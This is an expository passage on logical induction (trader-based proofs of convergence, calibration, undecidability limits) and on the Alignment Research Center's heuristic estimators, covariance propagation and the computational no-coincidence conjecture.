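The proof also limits what each trader can gain. A copy of the k-th trader with budget b can never be worth more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. If the trader that corrects the prices of S and not-S were the thousandth on the list, with a budget of $1, the limit would be more than 10^301 dollars. It would take that trader more than 10^303 days to reach the limit at 4 cents a day, so the limit alone would allow the prices 0.30 and 0.50 to last that long.

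The order of the list therefore matters a great deal in practice, but the definition does not specify it. The running time depends on this order and on the order in which MarketMaker tries possible prices. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions to make the theorems clear and do not regard the algorithm as practical.

### Why the experts are traders and not forecasters

Many prediction methods combine the advice of experts. Solomonoff's method, for example, averages the predictions of many programs, giving more weight to those that are simple or have predicted well. In 2012, Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used a betting market to combine predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues extend this idea to every sentence of a formal language.

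A trader in logical induction need not have an opinion about whether any sentence is true. For example, a trader can buy both S and not-S whenever their prices sum to less than 1, whatever S means. A forecaster would have to assign S a probability, and knowing that the probabilities of S and not-S should sum to 1 is not enough to determine it.

This matters because knowledge about mathematics often comes in separate pieces. Suppose one trader's bets have pushed the price of "f(7) = 0" to 0.8, and another's have pushed the price of "f(7) = 1" to 0.6. A third trader that recognises only that the two sentences exclude each other can sell 0.4 shares in each and receive 56 cents. Once the deductive process has published the exclusion, the trader owes at most 40 cents, so it gains at least 16 cents without knowing the value of f(7). Its selling also tends to push the sum of the prices down towards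 1. The trader can do this only because it sees the market's prices, which combine the bets of all the traders, including its own.

The algorithm starts with very little information about what the sentences mean. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if we number the basic sentences of PA, the deductive process outputs only statements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". The traders have to infer everything else about arithmetic from the patterns in these statements.

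Garrabrant and colleagues offer this explanation of the algorithm's success as speculation. They also acknowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. When the price of a conjecture rises after a new theorem is proved, the change results from the combined trades of a long list of programs. The algorithm has no rule like Bayes' theorem for how much the price should have changed.

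## What logical induction guarantees, and what it leaves undefined

The logical induction criterion requires only that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other desirable properties from it, usually by describing an efficient trader that would exploit the prices if they lacked the property. Some of the theorems concern the price of a single sentence in the limit, and others concern a sequence of sentences, with a new one to predict each day. None of them determines the price of a particular sentence on a particular day.

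Below, the market is a logical inductor over PA, so its deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds inconsistent with PA. We assume PA is consistent.

### Why every price converges

The price of every sentence approaches a limit. Suppose instead that the price of S kept swinging, falling below 0.40 infinitely often and rising above 0.60 infinitely often. A trader could then buy low and sell high. Garrabrant and colleagues sketch this argument with a trader that switches abruptly between buying and selling. The following version is continuous, as the criterion requires:

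- At 0.40 or below, the trader buys whatever it needs to hold exactly one share. Between 0.40 and 0.45, it buys only a fraction of that amount, shrinking steadily to nothing at 0.45.
- Between 0.45 and 0.55, it does nothing.
- At 0.60 or above, it sells everything it holds. Between 0.55 and 0.60, it sells only a fraction, growing steadily from nothing at 0.55.

| Day | Price of S | Trade | Shares held | Cash |
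|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | Buys 1 | 1 | −$0.38 |
| 2 | 0.50 | None | 1 | −$0.38 |
| 3 | 0.62 | Sells 1 | 0 | $0.24 |
| 4 | 0.43 | Buys 0.4 | 0.4 | $0.07 |
| 5 | 0.39 | Buys 0.6 | 1 | −$0.17 |
| 6 | 0.57 | Sells 0.4 | 0.6 | $0.06 |
| 7 | 0.61 | Sells 0.6 | 0 | $0.43 |

The trader buys only below $0.45 and sells only above $0.55, so it gains at least 10 cents from each complete swing of the price. It never holds more than one share, so its net worth never falls below −$0.45, even in a world where S is false. Its strategy is quick to write down, because a simple formula gives each day's holding from the previous day's. If the swings never ended, this trader would exploit the market.

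A sequence of prices that does not converge must cross some gap infinitely often, and the same strategy works for any gap. So the price of every sentence S converges over time, whether PA proves S, refutes it or leaves it undecided, and the trader does not need to know which.

The limiting prices are also coherent. If PA proves S but the price of S settled at 0.95, a trader could buy a share each day once the deductive process had established S, gaining about 5 cents a day. If PA proves that A and B are incompatible, but the price of "A or B" settled below the sum of their prices, a trader could repeatedly buy "A or B" and sell A and B. In the limit, a logical inductor therefore defines a probability distribution over the completions of PA. Demski's process of drawing sentences at random also defines such a distribution.

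If PA leaves S undecided, the limit of its price is neither 0 nor 1. Suppose a trader starts with a dollar and buys one share of S when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar. If the price tended to 0, the number of shares would grow without bound, and each would be worth $1 in the worlds where S is true. PA never rules these worlds out, so the trader would exploit the market. The same argument applied to not-S shows that the price of S cannot tend to 1.

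A theory can have infinitely many axioms, so a positive probability for each axiom is not enough to give the whole theory a positive probability. Suppose a predictor gave each of set theory's infinitely many axioms an independent probability of 1/2. The probability that the first twenty were all true would be about one in a million, and the probability that all of them were true would be 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with a logical inductor's limiting probabilities. If a program can list a set of sentences that are jointly consistent with PA, the conjunctions of those sentences all have limiting probabilities above some fixed positive number.

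### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

Many simpler procedures have coherent limits, but a logical inductor must also price many sentences accurately before anyone could prove or refute them. If a quickly computable sequence S₁, S₂, … contains only theorems, the price of Sₙ on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are.

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and PA can prove this for each input n by running the program, but not for all inputs at once. If the run for input n takes until day 10^n, the deductive process falls further and further behind. Even so, the market's price on day n for the claim about input n approaches $1 as n grows.

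The trader in this theorem's proof waits for a day n on which a share of Sₙ costs less than 90 cents. It buys one share and makes no further trade until the deductive process has confirmed Sₙ. Then it looks for another sentence in the sequence with a price below 90 cents. It risks less than 90 cents at a time and gains more than 10 cents with each purchase, so it would exploit the market if the price were that low on infinitely many days. The waits may become extremely long, but the criterion sets no deadline for making a profit.

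Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy and the program that generates the sentences to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for stating correct results without proof. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had checked it.

Logical inductors learn relations between sentences in the same way. Suppose a program can quickly write out groups of seven sentences, and PA proves that exactly three in each group are true. For large n, the prices of the sentences in the n-th group on day n then add up to nearly 3, even if nobody can tell which three are true. This property implies inductive coherence, a requirement that an earlier algorithm by Garrabrant and other co-authors satisfied.

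For some sequences of sentences, no efficient method predicts which are true better than going by the overall frequency of true ones. One example is the sequence "the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where the Ackermann function Ack grows faster than any fixed tower of exponents. Each sentence is easy to write down, but computing the digit takes far too long. If these digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the n-th sentence on day n tends to 0.10.

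A sequence of sentences that PA proves or refutes is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if p is the limiting share of true sentences in every infinite part that an efficient rule can select. The rule may assign fractional weights to sentences and use the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for such a sequence, the price of the n-th sentence on day n tends to p. If the price stayed near 0.15 for sentences that are true 10% of the time, a seller would gain about 5 cents per share on average. The seller must limit the number of unsettled bets and so can sell shares in only some of the sentences, but pseudorandomness ensures that the frequency of truth among those sentences is also 10%.

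This theorem generalises the Benford algorithm's result. The price of 0.10 applies only until the deductive process has had time to compute the digit.

### Calibration when mistakes come in clusters

Like Kosoy's optimal estimators, logical inductors are calibrated, so about 80% of the sentences to which they assign a probability near 0.80 are true. This holds on sequences of sentences that PA proves or refutes, provided that the frequency of truth converges. If it does not, even sensible probabilities can look badly calibrated most of the time.

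Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a cluster says that the same remote digit of pi is even, so they are all true or all false. A predictor that cannot compute the digits should give each sentence probability 1/2. If the cluster of 1,000 is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, or about 90%. If the next cluster, of 10,000, is false, at most 1,111 of the first 11,111 are true, or about 10%. The frequency of true sentences keeps swinging, although 1/2 was a reasonable prediction every time.

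For such sequences, the theorem guarantees only that the average difference between price and truth value returns close to 0 infinitely often. The average is guaranteed to tend to 0 if the predictor gets good feedback, which roughly means that an efficient program can find out whether one sentence is true before the market prices the next. A separate theorem shows that the prices for the clusters still tend to 1/2. It uses a weaker definition of pseudorandomness, which tests only selections of sentences that are spaced far enough apart.

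A forecaster whose "80%" predictions come true only 70% of the time can fake calibration by also labeling some certainties 80%, which raises the group's success rate. The theorems therefore also cover any selection of sentences that an efficient rule can make from the prices. For each such selection, if the average difference between price and truth value converges, it converges to 0.

### No program can say when a price is reliable

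All these results hold eventually, but a user would also want to know how long to wait, for example the day after which the price of a given theorem stays above 0.99. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable function gives such a day for every theorem.

Suppose there were a program f that took any sentence S and any whole number k and always returned a day. Suppose also that whenever PA proves S, the price of S stays above 1 − 1/k from day f(S, k) onwards. We could then determine whether PA proves any given sentence S:

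1. Start searching for a proof of S. Meanwhile, for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on, calculate the price of S on day f(S, k) or day k, whichever is later.
2. If PA proves S, the search eventually finds a proof, and every calculated price is above 1 − 1/k.
3. If PA does not prove S, the price of S has a limit below 1, such as 0.9. The calculated prices approach 0.9 while 1 − 1/k approaches 1, so some calculated price eventually falls short. This shows that S is not a theorem.

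One of the two searches always ends, so the procedure would decide provability in PA. No program can do that, so f does not exist. The third step uses non-dogmatism. An undecided sentence's probability may settle at 0.999999, and an observer who sees this value cannot tell whether it will continue to rise towards 1.

The algorithm's upper limit on each trader's winnings does not give a useful date by which prices become accurate either, because the trader that buys theorems at low prices waits for a proof after every purchase, and the market may misprice other theorems in the meantime.

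The impossibility proof relies on sentences that may be undecided. For a digit of pi, we can calculate in advance how long the computation will take, and a predictor can copy the answer when the computation ends. Restricting the predictor to such sentences would remove the obstacle but would also exclude most conjectures.

### Replacing any finite stretch of prices

The criterion does not constrain the prices on any finite set of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, setting every price to 0 on day 23, including the price of "1+1=2", would not affect whether a market satisfies the criterion.

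To see why, suppose that some trader exploits the altered market. A trader in the original market can imitate it by not trading on the days when the prices differ and making the same trades on later days. Those trades may depend on the altered prices, but the imitator can store those prices in a table in its program, and the table is finite if only finitely many sentences had a price above 0 on those days. The two traders' net worth differs only by what the first one gained or lost on finitely many days, which is a bounded amount. So the imitator exploits the original market.

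We can therefore take any logical inductor and, for the first billion days, fix its price for the twin prime conjecture at 0.001 or make it alternate between 0 and 1, and the result is still a logical inductor. This is a different problem from the uncomputable dates. Any given inductor's price for a given theorem stays above 0.99 after some day, although no general method can find that day. But no single day works for every inductor, even for "1+1=2", because whichever day we choose, some inductor still has a price below 0.99 after it.

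### Inductors that never agree

Two logical inductors over PA must agree in the limit about every sentence that PA proves or refutes, but they may disagree about Gödel's sentence G, which PA leaves undecided. We can construct one whose price for G converges to at least 0.90 by adding a trader to the firm whose trades the algorithm sets its prices against. The added trader buys G only when its price is below 0.90, buys less as the price approaches 0.90, and stops if it ever holds 30 shares.

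1. The added trader can lose at most 30 × $0.90 = $27, and the rest of the firm can lose at most $2. The proof that no efficient trader exploits the market works for any finite limit on the firm's losses, so the new market is still a logical inductor.
2. The whole firm never gains more than $1. Since the rest of it never loses more than $2, the added trader is never worth more than $3 in any possible world.
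3. PA does not refute G, so some possible worlds always make G true. In these worlds, the added trader gains more than 10 cents on every share, so it must always hold fewer than 30.
4. If the price of G settled below 0.90, the trader would keep buying at a steady rate and would eventually hold 30 shares. The price must therefore settle at 0.90 or above.

Similarly, a trader that sells G whenever its price is above 0.10 produces a logical inductor whose price for G settles at 0.10 or below. With one buyer and one seller, we can bring the limit as close as we like to any number strictly between 0 and 1. The same construction works for every undecided sentence. If PA leaves Goldbach's conjecture undecided, the conjecture is true, yet some logical inductors will permanently give it a probability below 0.10.

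Garrabrant and colleagues prove a lower bound on the limiting price of any sentence S that PA does not refute. The price is at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ, the complexity of S, is the length of the shortest program that outputs S. The constant C depends on the inductor and can be very small, so the bound does not force two inductors to give S similar limiting prices.

Once we choose the deductive process, the order of the traders, and the order in which the algorithm tries possible prices, every price on every day is an exact number. The criterion gives no reason to prefer one set of choices to another, so it does not define a unique probability for an undecided sentence.

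### The seventeen requirements

Garrabrant and colleagues assess their result against the list of seventeen properties that they drew from earlier work.

| | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An algorithm computes and refines the probabilities | Met |
| 2 | The probabilities are coherent in the limit | Met |
| 3 | They are approximately coherent before then | Met along quickly computable sequences |
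| 4 | Unpredictable sentences get the frequency of truth among similar ones | Met for pseudorandom sequences |
| 5 | The probabilities are calibrated | Met when the frequencies settle |
| 6 | No sentence stays at 0 or 1 without a refutation or proof | Met in the limit |
| 7 | Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list has positive probability | Met in the limit |
| 8 | Predictions match Solomonoff's, given enough time | Met, up to a constant factor |
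| 9 | Conditional probabilities behave properly | Met for consistent conditions |
| 10 | The predictor knows its own current probabilities | Met approximately |
| 11 | It trusts its future probabilities | Met approximately |
| 12 | No efficient betting strategy exploits it | Met by definition |
| 13 | Checking every instance of a law leads to certainty about it | Impossible together with 1 and 2 |
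| 14 | The algorithm runs efficiently | Not met |
| 15 | It can direct its effort to a chosen question | Not met |
| 16 | It answers questions about impossible situations | Unclear |
| 17 | Old evidence can support a new theory | Unclear |

"Logical Induction" presents a criterion designed to meet only the first and twelfth requirements, and treats the fact that it also meets the other ten as evidence that it captures part of good reasoning about logic. The paper acknowledges that readers may disagree about properties that hold only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly.

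The thirteenth requirement reflects the common habit of becoming more confident in a law after seeing instances of it. For example, the Collatz conjecture states that if we start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we eventually reach 1. People often become more confident in it after learning that a computer has checked every number up to some large bound. In *how much is known about the inference rules of logical* (2020), Eigil Rischel asks whether logical inductors follow two rules of this kind. The first is that observing an instance of a law never makes the law less probable, and the second is that the law's probability tends to 1 as the number of favourable instances grows.

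Donald Hobson replies that logical inductors break the second rule, because they cannot rule out structures that satisfy PA but contain extra elements for which the law fails. So if PA proves every instance of the Collatz conjecture but not the conjecture itself, the conjecture's probability stays below 1, as it does with Demski's prior. Hobson notes that a program could keep raising a law's probability until it found a counterexample, but such a program would give some false statements a probability of almost 1.

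The first rule holds in the limit because the limiting prices are coherent. A commenter guesses that some inductors break it at finite stages. This is correct, because we can replace any finite stretch of an inductor's prices and still have an inductor. For example, we could make the price of the Collatz conjecture fall after each of the first million successful checks.

Logical inductors do generalise in a weaker sense. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1. The price of "PA is consistent", which covers proofs of every length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor refute that sentence. Similarly, if a program never halts, the price on day n of "this program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0, but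 the price of "this program never halts" may not tend to 1.

The fourteenth and fifteenth requirements concern the use of computing time. The algorithm spreads its effort over whatever sentences its traders trade, so an engineer who needs to know by tonight whether a particular program will crash cannot direct it to that question. The algorithm also has no way to determine whether further computation is worth the time it takes. Savage wanted a theory of probability that could do this in 1967.

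The seventeenth requirement is Glymour's puzzle about Einstein and the orbit of Mercury. A logical inductor can accommodate Garber's answer, since the probability it assigns to "H implies E" can rise when someone finds a proof. But the criterion does not require the probability of H to rise as a result, let alone by a particular amount.

### What if a false sentence were true?

A *counterpossible* question asks what would follow if something logically impossible were the case. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies everything, so every answer is correct. But mathematicians still distinguish good answers from bad ones. For example, they might say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity, because the proof of the theorem depends on that property.

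Decision theorists need such answers because some decision methods compare what would happen under each available action. Suppose a deterministic program must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and it outputs "10". PA then refutes "the program outputs 5", so it proves both "if the program outputs 5, it receives $0" and "if the program outputs 5, it receives $1,000". A program that compared its options by searching for such implications could reach absurd conclusions about the action it does not take. Soares and Fallenstein raised this problem for deterministic decision methods.

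A logical inductor can estimate the probability of A given B with a conditional price, which is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. Suppose that early on, "the program outputs 5" costs 20 cents and "the program outputs 5 and receives $5" costs 19 cents. The estimated probability that the program receives $5 if it outputs 5 is then 0.95, which is sensible.

This works only while the false sentence, B, still has a substantial price. If the price of B later falls to 0.0002 and the price of "A and B" falls to 0.00001, their ratio is 0.05, although both prices are within 0.0002 of the correct value, 0. The ratio can also exceed 1, because the prices may not yet reflect that "A and B" is at most as probable as B. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which "A and B" has a price of 0.12 and B has a price of 0.01. The ratio would imply a probability of 1,200%, so their definition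 caps conditional probabilities at 1.

*Logical Induction* proves that the conditional prices given a sentence B form a logical inductor over PA with B as an additional axiom. If B is consistent with PA, the conditional prices have all the guarantees of any other logical inductor. If PA refutes B, the theorem is still true but gives no guarantee. Once the deductive process has refuted B, no possible world remains in which to value a trader's shares, so no trader can count as exploiting the market, whatever the conditional prices are. A logical inductor also tends to give false sentences low prices long before the deductive process refutes them, so the conditional prices, which are calculated by dividing by the price of B, become unreliable even sooner.

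### The comparison with Solomonoff

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty and compare it with the universal semimeasure, an uncomputable ideal for sequence prediction. By this standard, slow convergence and enormous running times are not serious objections to logical induction.

The two methods are also related mathematically. Suppose we add to the language of PA an infinite list of new basic sentences that PA's axioms don't mention, such as "the first bit from this instrument is 1". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices of a logical inductor give every finite string of such bits at least C times the probability that the universal semimeasure gives it, for some fixed positive C. If C were 1/1,000, the inductor's total loss (minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed bits) would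 exceed the semimeasure's by at most about 10 bits, however long the sequence.

The reverse does not hold, because the limiting prices give positive probability to the set of bit sequences that encode completions of PA, while the semimeasure gives that set probability 0. A program can approximate the semimeasure from below, so if the semimeasure gave the set positive probability, a program could use random sampling to produce a completion of PA with positive probability, which is impossible. This argument does not apply to the limiting prices, because no program can approximate them from below.

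The comparison is a good defence of an uncomputable ideal, but a weaker one of the criterion as a definition of probability. This is because different versions of the semimeasure usually agree given enough data, whereas PA provides no data about an undecided sentence that would force two inductors to agree.

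## Estimates computed from the arguments at hand

There is a short argument, though not a proof, that infinitely many twin primes exist. A logical inductor cannot take this argument into account when someone presents it, and would come to rely on such arguments only after they had correctly predicted whether many other sentences were true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a program that instead takes arguments as input and returns the estimate they support.

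They compare it to a proof checker, which can confirm a statement only when given a valid proof. The proposed program would always return a number, which could change as it receives more arguments. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center. The center hopes to use such a program on neural networks because testing a network on examples can miss rare failures.

### Twin primes below one million

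The density of primes near x is about 1/ln x, but this does not determine how often x and x + 2 are both prime, and nobody has proved a formula for that. Christiano and colleagues use a rule they call the *presumption of independence*. If we have probabilities for A and B but no information about how they are related, we estimate Pr(A and B) as Pr(A) × Pr(B). If someone later points out a relation, we revise the estimate.

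Under this rule, the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up over all x below one million gives about 6,250 pairs. The simpler formula N/(ln N)², which Christiano and colleagues use, gives 5,240 because it does not account for the higher density of primes among smaller numbers.

But x and x + 2 are related. Half of all numbers are odd, so if the two were independent, both would be odd a quarter of the time. Since x + 2 is odd whenever x is, both are odd half the time, and we should double the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. If the two were independent, 3 would divide neither of them 4/9 of the time, but this happens only when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which is 1/3 of the time. We should therefore multiply by 3/4. Each larger prime gives a similar but smaller correction.

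| Relations taken into account | Correction | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | × 2 | 12,494 |
| Also by 3 | × 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Also by 5 | × 15/16 | 8,785 |
| Also by 7 | × 35/36 | 8,541 |
| By every prime | × 1.3203 in all | 8,248 |

The true count is 8,169, so the last estimate is about 1% too high. The first correction was valid, but it moved the estimate further from the truth.

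The expected number of pairs grows without limit as we consider larger numbers. If we also treat the pairs as independent of one another, the probability that there are infinitely many is 1. The conjecture still isn't certain, because this probability reflects only chance given the relations noticed so far, not the possibility that someone will notice another. For example, the same reasoning gives probability 1 to the claim that x and x + 1 are both prime infinitely often, until we notice that one of them is always even.

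Such revisions can be drastic. Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, Christiano and colleagues first estimate a 2.8% chance that a solution exists, and four further considerations successively change this to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%. For n = 3, they first estimate that a solution almost certainly exists, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Analysis shows that every large solution must arise from smaller ones in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimated probability falls from 1 to 0.

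In other cases the simple argument has been more accurate than a great mathematician's conjecture. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread, and in 1988 Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture.

Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since nobody has an exact standard for a good argument.

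These arguments can also support sentences that no proof will settle. Suppose a complicated program f outputs 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no apparent pattern. Consider the claim that, for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N outputs are 1s. If the outputs behave like fair coin tosses, the chance that the claim is false is below 10^−28. But a proof would probably have to use some structure in f, and there may be none. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such unprovable truths are common. If PA leaves the claim undecided, the logical induction criterion allows the claim's price to converge to any value strictly between 0 and 1, whereas the presumption of independence supports a probability very close to 1.

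### What a heuristic estimator must satisfy

A *heuristic estimator* is an efficient program G that takes a formal expression Y for some quantity and a set Π of arguments, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). To estimate the probability of a sentence, we let Y be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

1. *Constants.* If c is a number written out explicitly, G(c | Π) = c.
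2. *Linearity.* For any numbers a and b, G(aX + bY | Π) = a × G(X | Π) + b × G(Y | Π).
3. *Respect for proofs.* We can turn any proof that X ≥ 0 into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments Π contains.
4. *Order and repetition.* Rearranging or repeating the arguments does not change the estimate.
5. *Irrelevant arguments.* Adding an argument that has no bearing on X does not change the estimate of X.
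6. *Presumption of independence.* If Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

The last two are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related. None of the six requires logical omniscience, so an estimator may return 4.5 for a digit far into pi's decimal expansion until it receives a calculation of that digit.

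A simple estimator shows why respect for proofs is not enough. It accepts only proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds, and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds proved so far. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator then returns 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, although exactly one of the products is 1 and the rest are 0. A good estimator would return 1/4 for each.

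### Propagating covariances through a circuit

Christiano and colleagues describe a better algorithm for *arithmetic circuits*, calculations built from additions and multiplications. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and we want the mean of (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂).

The simplest method, *mean propagation*, tracks only means. It adds the means at every addition, which is exact, and multiplies them at every multiplication, as if the factors were independent. The factors have means 0 and 1, so the method returns 0. But the factors are related, since both contain z₂.

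*Covariance propagation* also tracks the covariance of every pair of quantities. The covariance is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so it is 0 if they are independent.

| Quantity | Mean | Covariance with z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0 | 0 |
| z₂ | 0 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₂ | 0 | 1 |
| 1 + z₂ | 1 | 1 |

Adding a constant to a quantity does not change its covariances, so the covariance of z₁ + z₂ with 1 + z₂ is also 1. The mean of the product is therefore 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. This is correct, because the product expands to z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂², where only the last term has a nonzero mean.

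In a longer circuit, the algorithm must also estimate how the product of two quantities is related to a third. It presumes that the three have no relation beyond their covariances, which gives

Cov(XY, Z) = Cov(X, Z) × mean of Y + Cov(Y, Z) × mean of X.

A more general version, *cumulant propagation*, can also track relations among three or more quantities. It sets every untracked relation to 0.

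A circuit with a million steps has about half a trillion pairs of steps, too many to track. In this system, an argument is a list of the pairs worth tracking. The algorithm combines two arguments by merging their lists.

However, this can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X with Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y with Z. Nobody has listed the pair X and Z, so the algorithm takes its covariance to be 0. Its estimate for the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

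1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2,

although a square is never negative. The algorithm meets the other requirements but fails to respect proofs. Replacing negative estimates with 0 would break linearity, because the estimates of the separate terms would still add up to −1.2. It would also discard the information in the covariances.

A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. When only covariances are missing, the algorithm can also avoid the problem by tracking every pair, though this takes more time. But the same failure occurs with relations among larger groups of quantities, and Christiano and colleagues know of no way to fix those cases without an exponential increase in running time.

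### Arguments chosen to mislead

Someone who chooses which heuristic arguments to present can push an estimate in either direction, just as Demski's manipulator can by selecting theorems. No one can lead a proof checker to a false conclusion by choosing which proofs to present.

In a finite version of one of the 2022 paper's examples, there are 300 unknown numbers, of which 100 equal 2 and 200 equal −1, so their sum is 0. The estimator has no information about which are which, so it estimates each number as the average, 0. Each argument calculates one of the numbers. Someone who presents only the arguments for the 2s can raise the estimate of the sum to 200, even though every calculation is correct.

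Letting an opponent answer does not solve the problem. If one side presents a 2 and the other a −1 in each round, the estimate after 100 rounds is 200 − 100 = 100. It returns to 0 only after someone calculates the remaining numbers, all of which are −1. For some infinite sums with a finite value, such a debate pushes the estimate up without limit. Even if a quantity provably lies between −1 and 1, selected arguments can sometimes make its estimate swing between those values forever.

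Christiano and colleagues reply that the estimate is still reasonable if nobody selected the arguments to mislead. An estimator that receives only the arguments cannot correct for selection, because the correction depends on how someone chose them. For example, if we know that someone presented the strongest argument they could find for a high value, the lack of a stronger one is evidence for a lower value.

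They also think the problem affects only badly behaved quantities such as these sums. For twin primes, they want the estimator to accept a formal version of the argument and then return nearly the same number whatever other arguments anyone adds. They write that if subtler selection could prevent this for ordinary quantities, it would call the whole project into question. They therefore concede the objection for some quantities, and for the rest they rely on a conjecture about an estimator that nobody has built.

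### Errors that nobody could have predicted

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) look for a further property that would distinguish good estimators from bad ones. They propose that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit should count as 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

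Before receiving the first proof, the estimator should estimate that its answer after receiving it will be 90. If it expected to return 91, it should have returned 91 already. The general rule, *iterated estimation*, says that if the arguments in Π′ are all in Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A second rule, *error orthogonality*, says that the estimate of any other quantity X should not help to predict the error either. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both contained in Π, then

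G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Otherwise, adding some multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would improve it.

These rules are hard to use as tests. A program could recognise a request to estimate G(Y | Π) and return G(Y | Π′), which would satisfy the first rule without improving its other estimates. The equations also contain the estimator's own code, so they give little guidance about what it should return for simple expressions.

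Christiano and colleagues therefore consider an objective version. They choose a probability distribution over expressions Y and call an estimator f *accurate* with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X is 0. Kosoy's orthogonality property is similar, but it covers every efficient test instead of a chosen list of predictors. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ is right on average, but it is not accurate with respect to c₁, because its error is 2c₁ and the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2.

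Two harder problems led Christiano and colleagues to conclude that the objective approach was unlikely to succeed. The first was estimating the mean of a product of related normal variables. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The second was estimating the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. To calculate the permanent, we choose one entry from each row and column in every possible way, multiply the entries in each choice, and add the products. For three simple predictors, statistical regression gives an accurate estimator, but its estimate is sometimes negative for a table of positive numbers. A more natural estimator avoids this but is not accurate.

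### Coincidences that should have a reason

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, for example, we would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this idea into an exact conjecture about circuits.

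A circuit of this kind takes a string of 3n bits and returns another string of 3n bits. It is *reversible* if every one of its gates is, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let P(C) be the property that no input to C ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time program V, which reads a reversible circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

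1. For every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V accepts C and π.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no π for which V accepts C and π.

Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit without structure. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 1/2^n of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none does is roughly e^(−2^n), which for n = 10 is about 10^−445. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has property P, a short π can give V enough of the reason.

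The center rejected a simpler version about circuits that always output 1. A verifier could recognise most of these by trying a few random inputs, without using the advice. The property would also be unsurprising, since many random circuits output the same value for every input.

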